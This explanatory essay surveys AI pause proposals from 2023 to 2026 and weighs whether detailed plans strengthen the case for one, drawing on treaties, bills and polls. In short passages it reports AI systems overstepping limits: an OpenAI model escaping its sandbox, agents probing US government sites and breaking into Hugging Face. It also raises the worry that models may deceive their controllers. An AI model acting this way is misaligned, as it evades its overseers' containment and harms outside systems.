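# How AI pauses have been designed, and whether concrete plans strengthen the case for one

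## What an AI pause is and who has proposed one

An AI pause is a temporary halt to some part of the development of the most capable AI systems. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was only a few paragraphs long, but researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI companies have since written draft treaties, year-by-year scenarios and bills, some of which specify the exact amount of computation that would become illegal. Whether that detail strengthens the case for a pause depends on how the plans work, which is hard to understand without knowing roughly how companies build these systems.

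### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Making one requires data (text, images and computer code), algorithms (the methods by which a program learns from the data) and specialised chips. During training, the chips process the data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to improve its outputs. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. After training, the company can run the model for its customers, a process called inference. Inference also needs chips but doesn't change the weights, so a halt to training need not take away any model that people already use.

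Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the practical speed, one H100 would take around 250 years to do that much computation, and two thousand would take six or seven weeks.

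Most plans that set a numerical limit count chips, because chips are easier to track than data or training methods. Anyone can copy a dataset, and a new training method fits in a short paper or a researcher's memory. Chips are physical objects, and Scher and colleagues point out that they are expensive and specialised, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are needed by the thousands for frontier work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how long it has run them, can calculate the maximum compute (processing power, measured in FLOP) it could have used. The weakness of this approach is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that give the same capability for less compute. If methods keep improving, a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models each year.

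The worry behind a pause is that companies may learn to make AI very capable before anyone learns to make it safe. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can yet give a model a particular goal by adjusting its weights by hand. They expect no second chance after a serious mistake with superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. AI also now speeds up AI research, so the time left for safety work could shrink. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The figure appears in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026),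 which opposes a ban. Some people who take AI risk seriously doubt that safety is falling behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's survey of a 2023 debate on pausing, records Nora Belrose's view that success at making language models behave was a good sign. Others replied that a model might say nice things to the people who control it and still have different goals, and the debate did not settle the question.

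### Four demands that share a name

David Manheim, who took part in the same debate, was surprised by how misleading the terms were and thought that many opponents were arguing against something different from what supporters wanted. People use "pause" to mean at least four different demands.

A short pause runs on the calendar. Everyone stops for a set time and then carries on. The 2023 letter is the standard example.

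A conditional pause depends on events, and in some proposals a company starts one only when it sees a particular danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders dated 3 September 2026, quotes pledges of this kind from three companies. Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems outgrew their ability to operate them safely, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The press release adds that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these pledges, which was too strong. Two weeks before, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Later that month the company paused again, after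 its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pledges therefore have some force, but the company that makes a pledge also decides when it has met the condition.

Other proposals would end the pause only when certain conditions are met. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants nobody to train systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group accepts that these conditions may never be met, in which case it thinks such systems should never be trained.

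Pacing means slowing AI progress to a chosen speed without stopping it. The term spread with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the world has "the option to buy time". Their reason is that each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

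OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, is closest to pacing. It commits OpenAI to keep building smarter AI and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits together and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

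A ban on superintelligence forbids creating a particular kind of system, so in principle it allows today's models and much further work on them. It may be permanent or include conditions for lifting it. As Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so a ban usually needs an accompanying limit on some earlier step in development. This is one reason some proposals include both a ban and a pause. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, for example, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has set its rules.

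### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after GPT-4 came out. Thousands of people signed it, including AI scientists and business leaders. They asked all AI companies to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and to use the time to write shared safety rules. If the companies did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

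The letter had no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4's training run, so outsiders could not have known which projects the pause would cover. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable, but the letter included no method for verifying it. It also had no test that a company had to pass before it started training again.

None of the leading companies stopped. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted the debate mentioned above, among people who all thought AI was dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, many of them had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find one who would argue for a six-month pause. People had signed to support various stronger or cleverer policies, and the letter was a compromise between them.

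Later plans try to answer the objections in that survey. One is that companies need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not stop anything. Another, called "compute overhang", is that chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, companies can use months of better hardware all at once, and AI advances in one jump instead of small steps. Small steps are probably safer, since people can find and fix faults in weaker systems first. A third objection is that a pause helps rivals who don't take part. If American companies stop and Chinese ones do not, the Americans lose part of their lead, and the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. The one benefit is more time to learn how to control AI and to prepare for it politically, and the letter's design was poor for both purposes. Safety researchers learn more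 from advanced models than from early ones, so six months just before dangerous AI would help them more than six months in 2023, and political preparation needs a plan for the time.

These objections come from one writer's account of a small group, and they mostly concern the fixed date and the lack of any way to restrain rivals. The overhang argument also assumes that companies can buy and stockpile chips freely throughout the pause, so it would be weaker against a plan that limits chips as well as training. The objections do show that "stop for six months" had too little detail to defend, even among people who wanted to slow AI down.

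Participants favoured several replacements. Some wanted to save the pause for the last moment before dangerous AI, some wanted it to last until a regulator existed, and some wanted a full stop for as long as governments could enforce one. PauseAI kept GPT-4 as the threshold. Under the October 2024 version of its proposal, a model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters (roughly, weights), if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its makers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs.

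### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, which drew tens of thousands of signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as Scher and colleagues quote it, and "strong public buy-in".

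The 2023 signatories gave a length of time but no test for resuming. The later signatories gave two tests instead, which answers the complaint that a pause simply runs out. But their statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, what poll or vote would count as buy-in, or any number that an inspector could check. A text this short has the advantage that people who expect the safety problem to take three years can sign it alongside people who expect it to take fifty. But a government that wanted to act on it would have to write almost everything itself. The next month, Scher and colleagues offered their draft treaty as a description of what such a prohibition could look like in practice, and they think it might have to last for decades.

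### The main proposals from 2023 to 2026

*How to not build AGI* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, sets out a way to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across all cognitive domains. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that reached the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* had been read in the White House, recommended a verified slowdown by the United States and China. This proposal, known as Plan A, is described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

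September 2026 was the busiest month for proposals. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, announced his bill with Representative Greg Casar on the 3rd and published an appeal the same day, *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026). On the 8th, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On the 23rd, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in a TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The companies, by contrast, promise to stop when a danger appears.

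| Proposal | Author | Date | Form | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | Open letter | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months |
| PauseAI Proposal | PauseAI | October 2024 (this version) | Outline of a treaty | No training beyond GPT-4's level until it is safe |
| *How to not build AGI* | Aguirre | February 2025 | Essay | Prevention of AGI |
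| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Public statement | Ban on superintelligence with two conditions for lifting it |
| MIRI draft agreement | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Treaty text | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | March 2026 | US bill | No new or upgraded AI data centres until a safety law passes |
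| Plan A | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Scenario and recommendation | US-China slowdown that delays superintelligence to 2040 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,171 AI company employees | July 2026 | Public statement | None yet; tools for pacing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | September 2026 | US bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause until a regulator sets rules |
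| Artificial Superintelligence Bill | Alex Sobel | September 2026 | UK bill | Ban on developing, deploying or operating superintelligence |
| *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* | Miotti | September 2026 | Magazine article | Immediate government ban on superintelligence |
| *People must remain in control of the future* | OpenAI | November 2026 | Company proposal | Agreed limits on AI's lead over people, with safeguards at each step |

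The proposals have not become more exact over time. The two that set FLOP limits date from 2024 and 2025, and several later proposals are broad appeals. The texts with the most signatures are among the shortest.

No government has adopted any of these proposals. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the American ban is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The British government has said it does not support Sobel's bill.

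## How a detailed plan changes the case for a pause

Writing a treaty or a year-by-year scenario takes months, but the people who do it think the detail strengthens the case for a pause. Between them they give five reasons, which a reader can accept or reject separately. First, nobody can judge a policy that has no details. Second, a detailed plan answers the complaint that a pause cannot be done. Third, parties that would stop if others stopped have specific terms to agree on. Fourth, the plan is ready when a crisis creates the political will. Fifth, it sets a standard that other policies have to beat.

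### Judging a policy

In the 2023 debate, David Manheim argued that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means little when it has no details, and that most discussion of a moratorium had none. He wanted to know what it would cover, when and how it would work, and what governments should do first. His own outline left existing systems in use and allowed academic research on them. Regulators would sort future models into those they banned, those that needed approval and those that anyone could deploy. Every country would also pass a law that, from 2025, banned training or using any system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body. Manheim wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous AI, but he knew of no concrete pause proposal he could support. None had clear criteria, the agreement of the necessary parties or a reasonable way to monitor compliance.

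The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay that predates Plan A, uses the term "applause lights" for proposals that only appeal to values nobody opposes. Its example is a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. Someone who tries to write down how that would happen may find that they had little in mind beyond the idea that democracy is good. A call to "pause until it is safe" also risks being an applause light.

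Deciding whether a policy is worth having requires comparing its drawbacks with its benefits, and for a pause both vary enormously. A six-month break might cost a company almost nothing, while the MIRI draft agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and it would ban some research, possibly for decades. A person who supports "a pause" might mean either. Manheim's point therefore holds for anyone choosing a policy, though Manheim himself left the exact limits to negotiators. It has less force against a campaign that only wants politicians to take up the subject, because people can often sensibly judge an aim without the details, as when a voter wants lower taxes before seeing a budget.

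### Showing that a pause could be done

Manheim also thought that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce one. A detailed plan directly addresses this kind of objection. A single workable design refutes the claim that no pause could work, and a critic who rejects the design has to identify the step that would fail.

The designs have become more complete. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) noted that few people had tried to draft concrete proposals, and proposed a treaty. Countries would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, report the locations of their large concentrations of chips, and rehearse stopping a training run in an emergency. They would promise only to negotiate in good faith on inspections, which are the hard part. Two years later, Scher and colleagues described how governments could find the chips through supply-chain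 records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and how inspectors could then monitor them. They also estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research that they want to ban, which would make the ban easier to police. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out now, though advances in AI could weaken it.

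Writing a plan can also reveal work that the planners had overlooked. When the AI Futures Project drafted its scenario, it wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. The group then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop this technology earlier in the scenario, and also changed what it wants governments to do today.

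Often, though, people who say a pause can't be done mean that nobody will do it, and a detailed plan can't create the political will. Scher and colleagues say that the will for their agreement does not exist yet. Plan A deliberately leaves this problem out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario assumes the government follows its recommendations. Other countries still have to behave realistically, which includes trying to cheat when they would benefit. Plan A is therefore a fair test of whether the policy would work once the United States adopted it, but it hardly tests whether the United States would adopt it.

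The practical steps rest on the planners' own estimates too. One reader of Plan A criticized it by writing a similar scenario, about how governments might try to slow research on algorithms. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper on a new training method but leaves out too much for outsiders to reconstruct it. Academics begin to suspect that the method makes models smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined over an environmental issue. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. No catastrophe has followed, so nobody pursues the matter. The reader concluded that governments could not slow progress by more than a factor of two this way, and would do better to control physical things like chips and chip factories. This scenario is as speculative as Plan A, but it addresses a specific step,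 and a general call to "regulate AI research" would not have given the reader anything as definite to criticize.

### Giving rivals something to agree on

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station's main advantage as a meeting place was that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

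Some AI developers may be in a similar position. Scher and colleagues describe those who worry about catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, and report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. A hypothetical example shows how a plan could help. Suppose two developers each get 10 points if both stop, 4 if both race, 8 for racing while the other stops, and 0 for stopping while the other races. Let p be the chance that the other developer stops. Stopping is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so stopping is better when p is above two thirds. A public plan with a date and a limit might raise each developer's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.7. Both would then stop, even though their payoffs are the same as before. A vague call does less to raise these estimates because neither developer knows what the other would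 count as stopping.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12. Racing is then better than stopping at every value of p, so no focal point can help. Another reader of Plan A thought that the United States and China were in this position, since each could gain power by building AI beyond whatever limit they agreed. The usual reply is that inspections and penalties reduce the gain from cheating, which can bring the 12 back down to 8. That is a good reply, but it makes stopping depend mainly on enforcement, since a common text matters only once the parties have a reason to keep to it.

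Length is also a disadvantage, because people tend to converge on simple things. A founder of the campaign group PauseAI US has argued that "Pause NOW" is the clearest message and that attempts to time a pause perfectly make consensus harder. In detailed plans, the round numbers may be the easiest part to converge on. Miotti in 2023 and Scher and colleagues in 2025 both set the threshold for a ban at 10^24 FLOP. But a threshold that is easy to agree on can become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could achieve what took about nine times as much computation in 2023. Miotti expected this and wanted a review every year.

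### Having a plan ready for a crisis

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around" (quoted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). He thought the basic job of people like him was to develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them available until a crisis came.

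The political scientist John Kingdon published a more exact version in 1984. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, problems, policy ideas and politics run in three separate streams, and a "policy window" occasionally gives people a brief chance to join them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that politicians' attention shifts fast while solutions take shape slowly, and that most windows close before anyone can use them. According to *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, advocates can get round this by writing the proposal first and then waiting for a suitable problem. Scher and colleagues follow the same reasoning in wanting measures ready for negotiation and rapid adoption when world leaders decide to act. They expect delay to make the task harder, because chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities.

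The main difficulty, also from Kingdon's theory, is that a policy window can close because no single alternative emerges, as Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* notes. By the end of 2026, a president who wanted to slow AI down could choose between a near-total halt, a gradual US-China slowdown, a ban on data centres and several other plans. Adding more plans could slow agreement. Kingdon's followers also find that proposals do better when they look affordable and fit what decision makers already value, and a treaty that gives up America's lead in AI would struggle to meet either condition.

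In July 2026, within weeks of Plan A's release, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate of the chance that governments would follow Plan A from 15% to 18%, according to his interviewer at Lawfare, and lowered his estimate for the default course, racing ahead, from 30% to 20%. These are one man's guesses about his own proposal, but they suggest that a crisis may do more to discredit the present course than to promote any particular replacement.

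One way around this is to write plans that governments can adopt in pieces. Scher and colleagues include a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. A register of chips would also be useful under almost any of the alternatives. Friedman's argument still supports having a plan ready more than it supports any particular plan, since a plan can be ready and still be bad.

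### Setting a standard for other policies

Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the survey of the 2023 debate, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the AI Futures Project released the plan. He thinks nobody has a plan for what to do if AI becomes as powerful as its makers hope. Most people, he says, suggest slightly more or less regulation, or reacting to events as they come. He argues that even a regulator who reacts needs to know what to aim for. Of the reasons Kokotajlo gave him for publishing, the one he remembers best is that Plan A should set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, weaken safety rules to compete with China or retrain workers, voters should ask where the proposal leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. Alexander is not neutral, as some of his writing went into the scenario.

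The standard also applies to people who oppose a pause. The AI Futures Project asks those who want to beat China to AGI what the winner would do in the year or so before China caught up. Kokotajlo holds anyone who expects society to muddle through to the same standard. The essay compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid, which doesn't earn the firm the contract but lets the client reject unrealistic bids.

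This standard favours whoever has the most time to write. A contributor who had worked on Plan A for months said it was not the best plan he had seen, only the best that anyone had written up in such detail. A critic should also assume the same government for every proposal, because the comparison is unfair if one gets a wise government and another gets the actual one. The standard also makes small measures look bad even when they help. The essay's example is legal liability for AI companies, which would do little in a scenario where two companies are racing and one of them may be losing control of its AI. The writers accept that liability could still solve part of the problem, and that their method suits "grand plans" best. Within those limits, asking for a scenario is reasonable and not very burdensome, since they would accept one page.

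### What detail costs the people who want a pause

A detailed plan makes its drawbacks explicit. Scher and colleagues list theirs near the beginning: people would lose some benefits of AI, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and an authoritarian government could misuse some of the controls. They think the present race is worse on the last point, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. Opponents could still use the list to argue against the plan.

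A detailed plan can also divide people who thought they were allies. Plan A would have companies publish all new AI research and training from the data centres it covers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that publication lets everyone check that the rules are being followed, helps scientists study safety and stops one company or country from pulling far ahead. His team also expects companies to spend less on methods that competitors can read about at once. Scher and colleagues would instead forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. A reader who shared their worry wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge and security clearances for those who work with it. This reader thought that if researchers kept talking freely, somebody would probably find an algorithm so efficient that limits on big data centres would no longer matter.

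Plan A's defenders replied that if American and Chinese officials both sat in on secret research, both governments would know of any such algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other. Kokotajlo added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Everyone in this argument wants to delay superintelligence and could have signed a statement saying so. They disagree about whether researchers should have to publish their work or keep it secret, and a government would have to choose one.

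A detailed plan exposes disagreements that supporters of a pause already had. A short demand postpones those disagreements, which helps a campaign attract more people, as the nuclear freeze campaign did in the 1980s. But a legislature eventually has to settle them, and a coalition that discovers its differences only then may fall apart at a worse time.

Some supporters may leave as soon as any real rule looks possible. In 2023 a campaigner for a pause asked why people who had expected AI to kill everyone were now so unenthusiastic about stopping it. One reply was that they had imagined an ideal form of regulation that would probably never happen. Once regulation looked possible, they thought about how governments actually behave, and remembered the response to Covid and the attempt to ban TikTok. Another participant put the risk of extinction from AI at around 5% and feared that heavy regulation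 would raise the chance of permanent totalitarianism by more than it lowered that risk.

This evidence is thin because it comes from a few people in an online discussion who were partly guessing at other people's motives. Polls that compare vague and specific proposals are a better test. In 2023 there was also hardly any detailed plan to object to, so the doubters imagined the worst government they could. A text with narrow powers and an end date might have reassured some of them, which would mean they were objecting to the prospect of action rather than to the details of a plan.

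A different objection is that nobody needs a full plan before stopping something dangerous. David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, compares the situation to a house fire. He says the people inside should put it out before they find out why it started, buy more extinguishers or decide whether to turn the stove on again. Krueger has ideas for what could follow a stop, including a right to talk to a human when dealing with a large company, but he thinks these questions can wait and that everyone should have a say in them.

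He is right that a town doesn't need to agree on what to build next before it calls the fire brigade. But a fire stays out once it is cold, while a pause lasts only as long as companies and governments hold off on training, and some of them will want to start again. Whoever stops AI therefore needs to know from the first day how to keep it stopped. The analogy works better for the question of what to do with the time, but it still assumes that the time won't run out, and Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement collapses before anyone has decided how to use the time, the world ends up about where it started.

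### Whether added detail makes a plan less likely to work

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave higher probabilities. That cannot be right, because relations break off in every future where both things happen. The invasion supplies a cause for the break, which makes the story easier to imagine.

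In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is never more than P(A). If a scenario contains twenty events, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 12% chance of coming true. The AI Futures Project admits that its method of writing out scenarios in painstaking detail may lead writers to overrate a scenario's likelihood, and that a scenario doesn't show readers which parts the writers were sure of.

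A forecast is wrong if any of its events fails to happen, whereas a policy recommendation is a claim that things will go better if people follow it. An extra provision can make that more likely. Suppose that inspectors would catch 70% of attempts to cheat on a treaty. Adding protection for whistleblowers, who would expose half of the attempts that the inspectors miss, makes the treaty longer but raises the share caught to 85%.

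Other provisions add a condition that must be met for the plan to succeed. If a plan depends on a third country agreeing to host the data centres, and the chance of that is 80%, the condition reduces the plan's chance of success by a fifth. Leaving the condition out of the text improves the plan's chances only if the pause could work without it. If every version of the pause needs that agreement, a vague plan needs it too, though its supporters haven't accounted for it.

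Plan A recommends what the American government should do, and forecasts both China's response and a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The deal might still be a good idea if the dividend forecast were wildly wrong, but there would be no deal if China refused. A reader should therefore multiply the probabilities of only those events that the result depends on. Tversky and Kahneman's warning about vivid stories applies in either case, because someone who has just read a year-by-year account of a successful pause may trust it more than the steps deserve.

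### A worked example

A simple formula brings these effects together. Let *a* be the chance that governments adopt a plan and *w* the chance that it works if they do. *B* is the benefit if it works, and *C* is the cost of carrying it out, which they pay whether it works or not. The expected value of the proposal is then

V = a(wB − C)

Take B = 100 and C = 20. All the numbers here are invented.

| Proposal | a | w | V |
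|---|---|---|---|
| Vague call | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Detailed plan, if the details hold up | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Detailed plan, if the details show a serious flaw | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.2 |

The detailed plan is a fifth less likely to be adopted than the vague call, because some supporters dislike the details, but it is still worth more than twice as much. It would remain worth more until *a* fell below about 0.017. This gives some support to people who prefer a good plan with few backers to a poor one with many, but only if the details raise *w* that far.

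Once B and C are fixed, the value is positive only if *w*, the probability that the plan works, exceeds C divided by B, which is 20%. Below that threshold, popularity makes things worse because a higher *a* makes governments more likely to adopt a plan that fails too often to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo's increase from 15% to 18% would therefore be good news only if Plan A works more than 20% of the time.

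If governments would have carried out the vague version in the same way as the flawed plan in the last row, its chance of working was 0.15 all along, and its true value was −0.25. The estimate was 0.5 only because no one had worked out the details. Finding a flaw can therefore help people who want a pause. Suppose that, before writing the plan, they thought *w* was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.15. Proposing the plan regardless would be worth 0.5 on average. If they write it out first and are willing to drop it when it turns out badly, the average is 0.6, because they get 1.2 half the time and nothing otherwise.

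The formula leaves out the harm a failed pause might do by leaving the world worse off than no pause. Compute overhang could cause such harm if an agreement broke down after years of chip building. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he guessed that a hundred times as much compute would make AI research about ten times faster. If a failed pause does extra harm of 20, the detailed plan is worth 0.8 instead of 1.2, and the value of the vague call falls from 0.5 to −0.2. Plan A includes ways to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses, partly to limit this harm, whereas supporters of a call to "pause AI" have to assume that someone will come up with such a measure.

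Detail makes the case for a pause easier to test, which can strengthen or weaken it. Plan A already looks weaker on a point or two. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before a deal with China. He now thinks that serious regulation at home would be easier to get and would make the deal more likely. A plan can also fail when tested with mathematical models of whether rivals would keep an agreement, such as Gan's.

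Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and hold war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. His example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. Japanese commanders had rehearsed their attack, and in one rehearsal the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the attack would be a surprise, but the Americans knew it was coming, and Japan lost the battle.

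## Public support for vague and specific proposals

Nobody has measured how much added detail changes a plan's chance of adoption, and the amount used in the worked example was an assumption. But pollsters have been asking Americans about an AI pause since 2023, and their questions vary enough for the results to suggest which terms people object to.

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov asked about a six-month pause using several different wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities thought its figure was lower because its wording was more neutral.

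### What pollsters asked in 2025 and 2026

Later polls mostly found larger majorities. In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause and asked whether they agreed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised both open appeals, asked about an immediate pause. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between two policies at a time. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked about the Sanders-Casar bill within days of its announcement, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the results.

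| Pollster | Sample | Proposal in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
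| AI Policy Institute | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

The two AI Policy Institute results are the most useful in the table because both test the same ban. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 45. The institute concluded that the 63% were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition, which fits the numbers. The headline finding of a September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, is similarly that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

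Most of the polls that found big majorities for a pause gave people no moderate alternative, and it is easier to agree with a statement than to choose it over another policy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Taken literally, that would stop a good deal of frontier development, yet barely a fifth chose the temporary ban when they could choose standards instead.

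The standards option was both more specific and milder than the ban, so the survey can't show whether being specific won it more support. It listed what companies would have to guard against, including AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control. A fair test would randomly assign half of a sample to consider a vague ban and the other half a detailed ban of the same strictness.

The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% may have liked both or accepted one to get the other. The summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar also defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, while many people who hear the word probably imagine something much further off. Still, 63% of Republicans supported a proposal from two progressive legislators. Opposition to superintelligence itself also appears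 to be common. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building it.

### Duration, cost, China and enforcement

Pollsters have asked about a six-month pause, a "temporary" pause, and a pause until AI is proven safe. Support ranged only from 58% to 67%, but the polls also differed in date, sample and the kind of AI they mentioned, so they are weak evidence of how duration affects support. None of these pollsters asked about a pause lasting decades, as one under the MIRI draft agreement might, and people who support a temporary pause may not be thinking of one that long.

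Poll questions that mention a downside usually mention slower progress in AI. Demand Progress, the campaign group that published *Instead of Listening to Americans*, released a poll in which 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, and 57% wanted more government oversight even if AI advanced more slowly. The group also cited a Gallup finding that 80% of Americans wanted the government to put safety first even if that slowed development.

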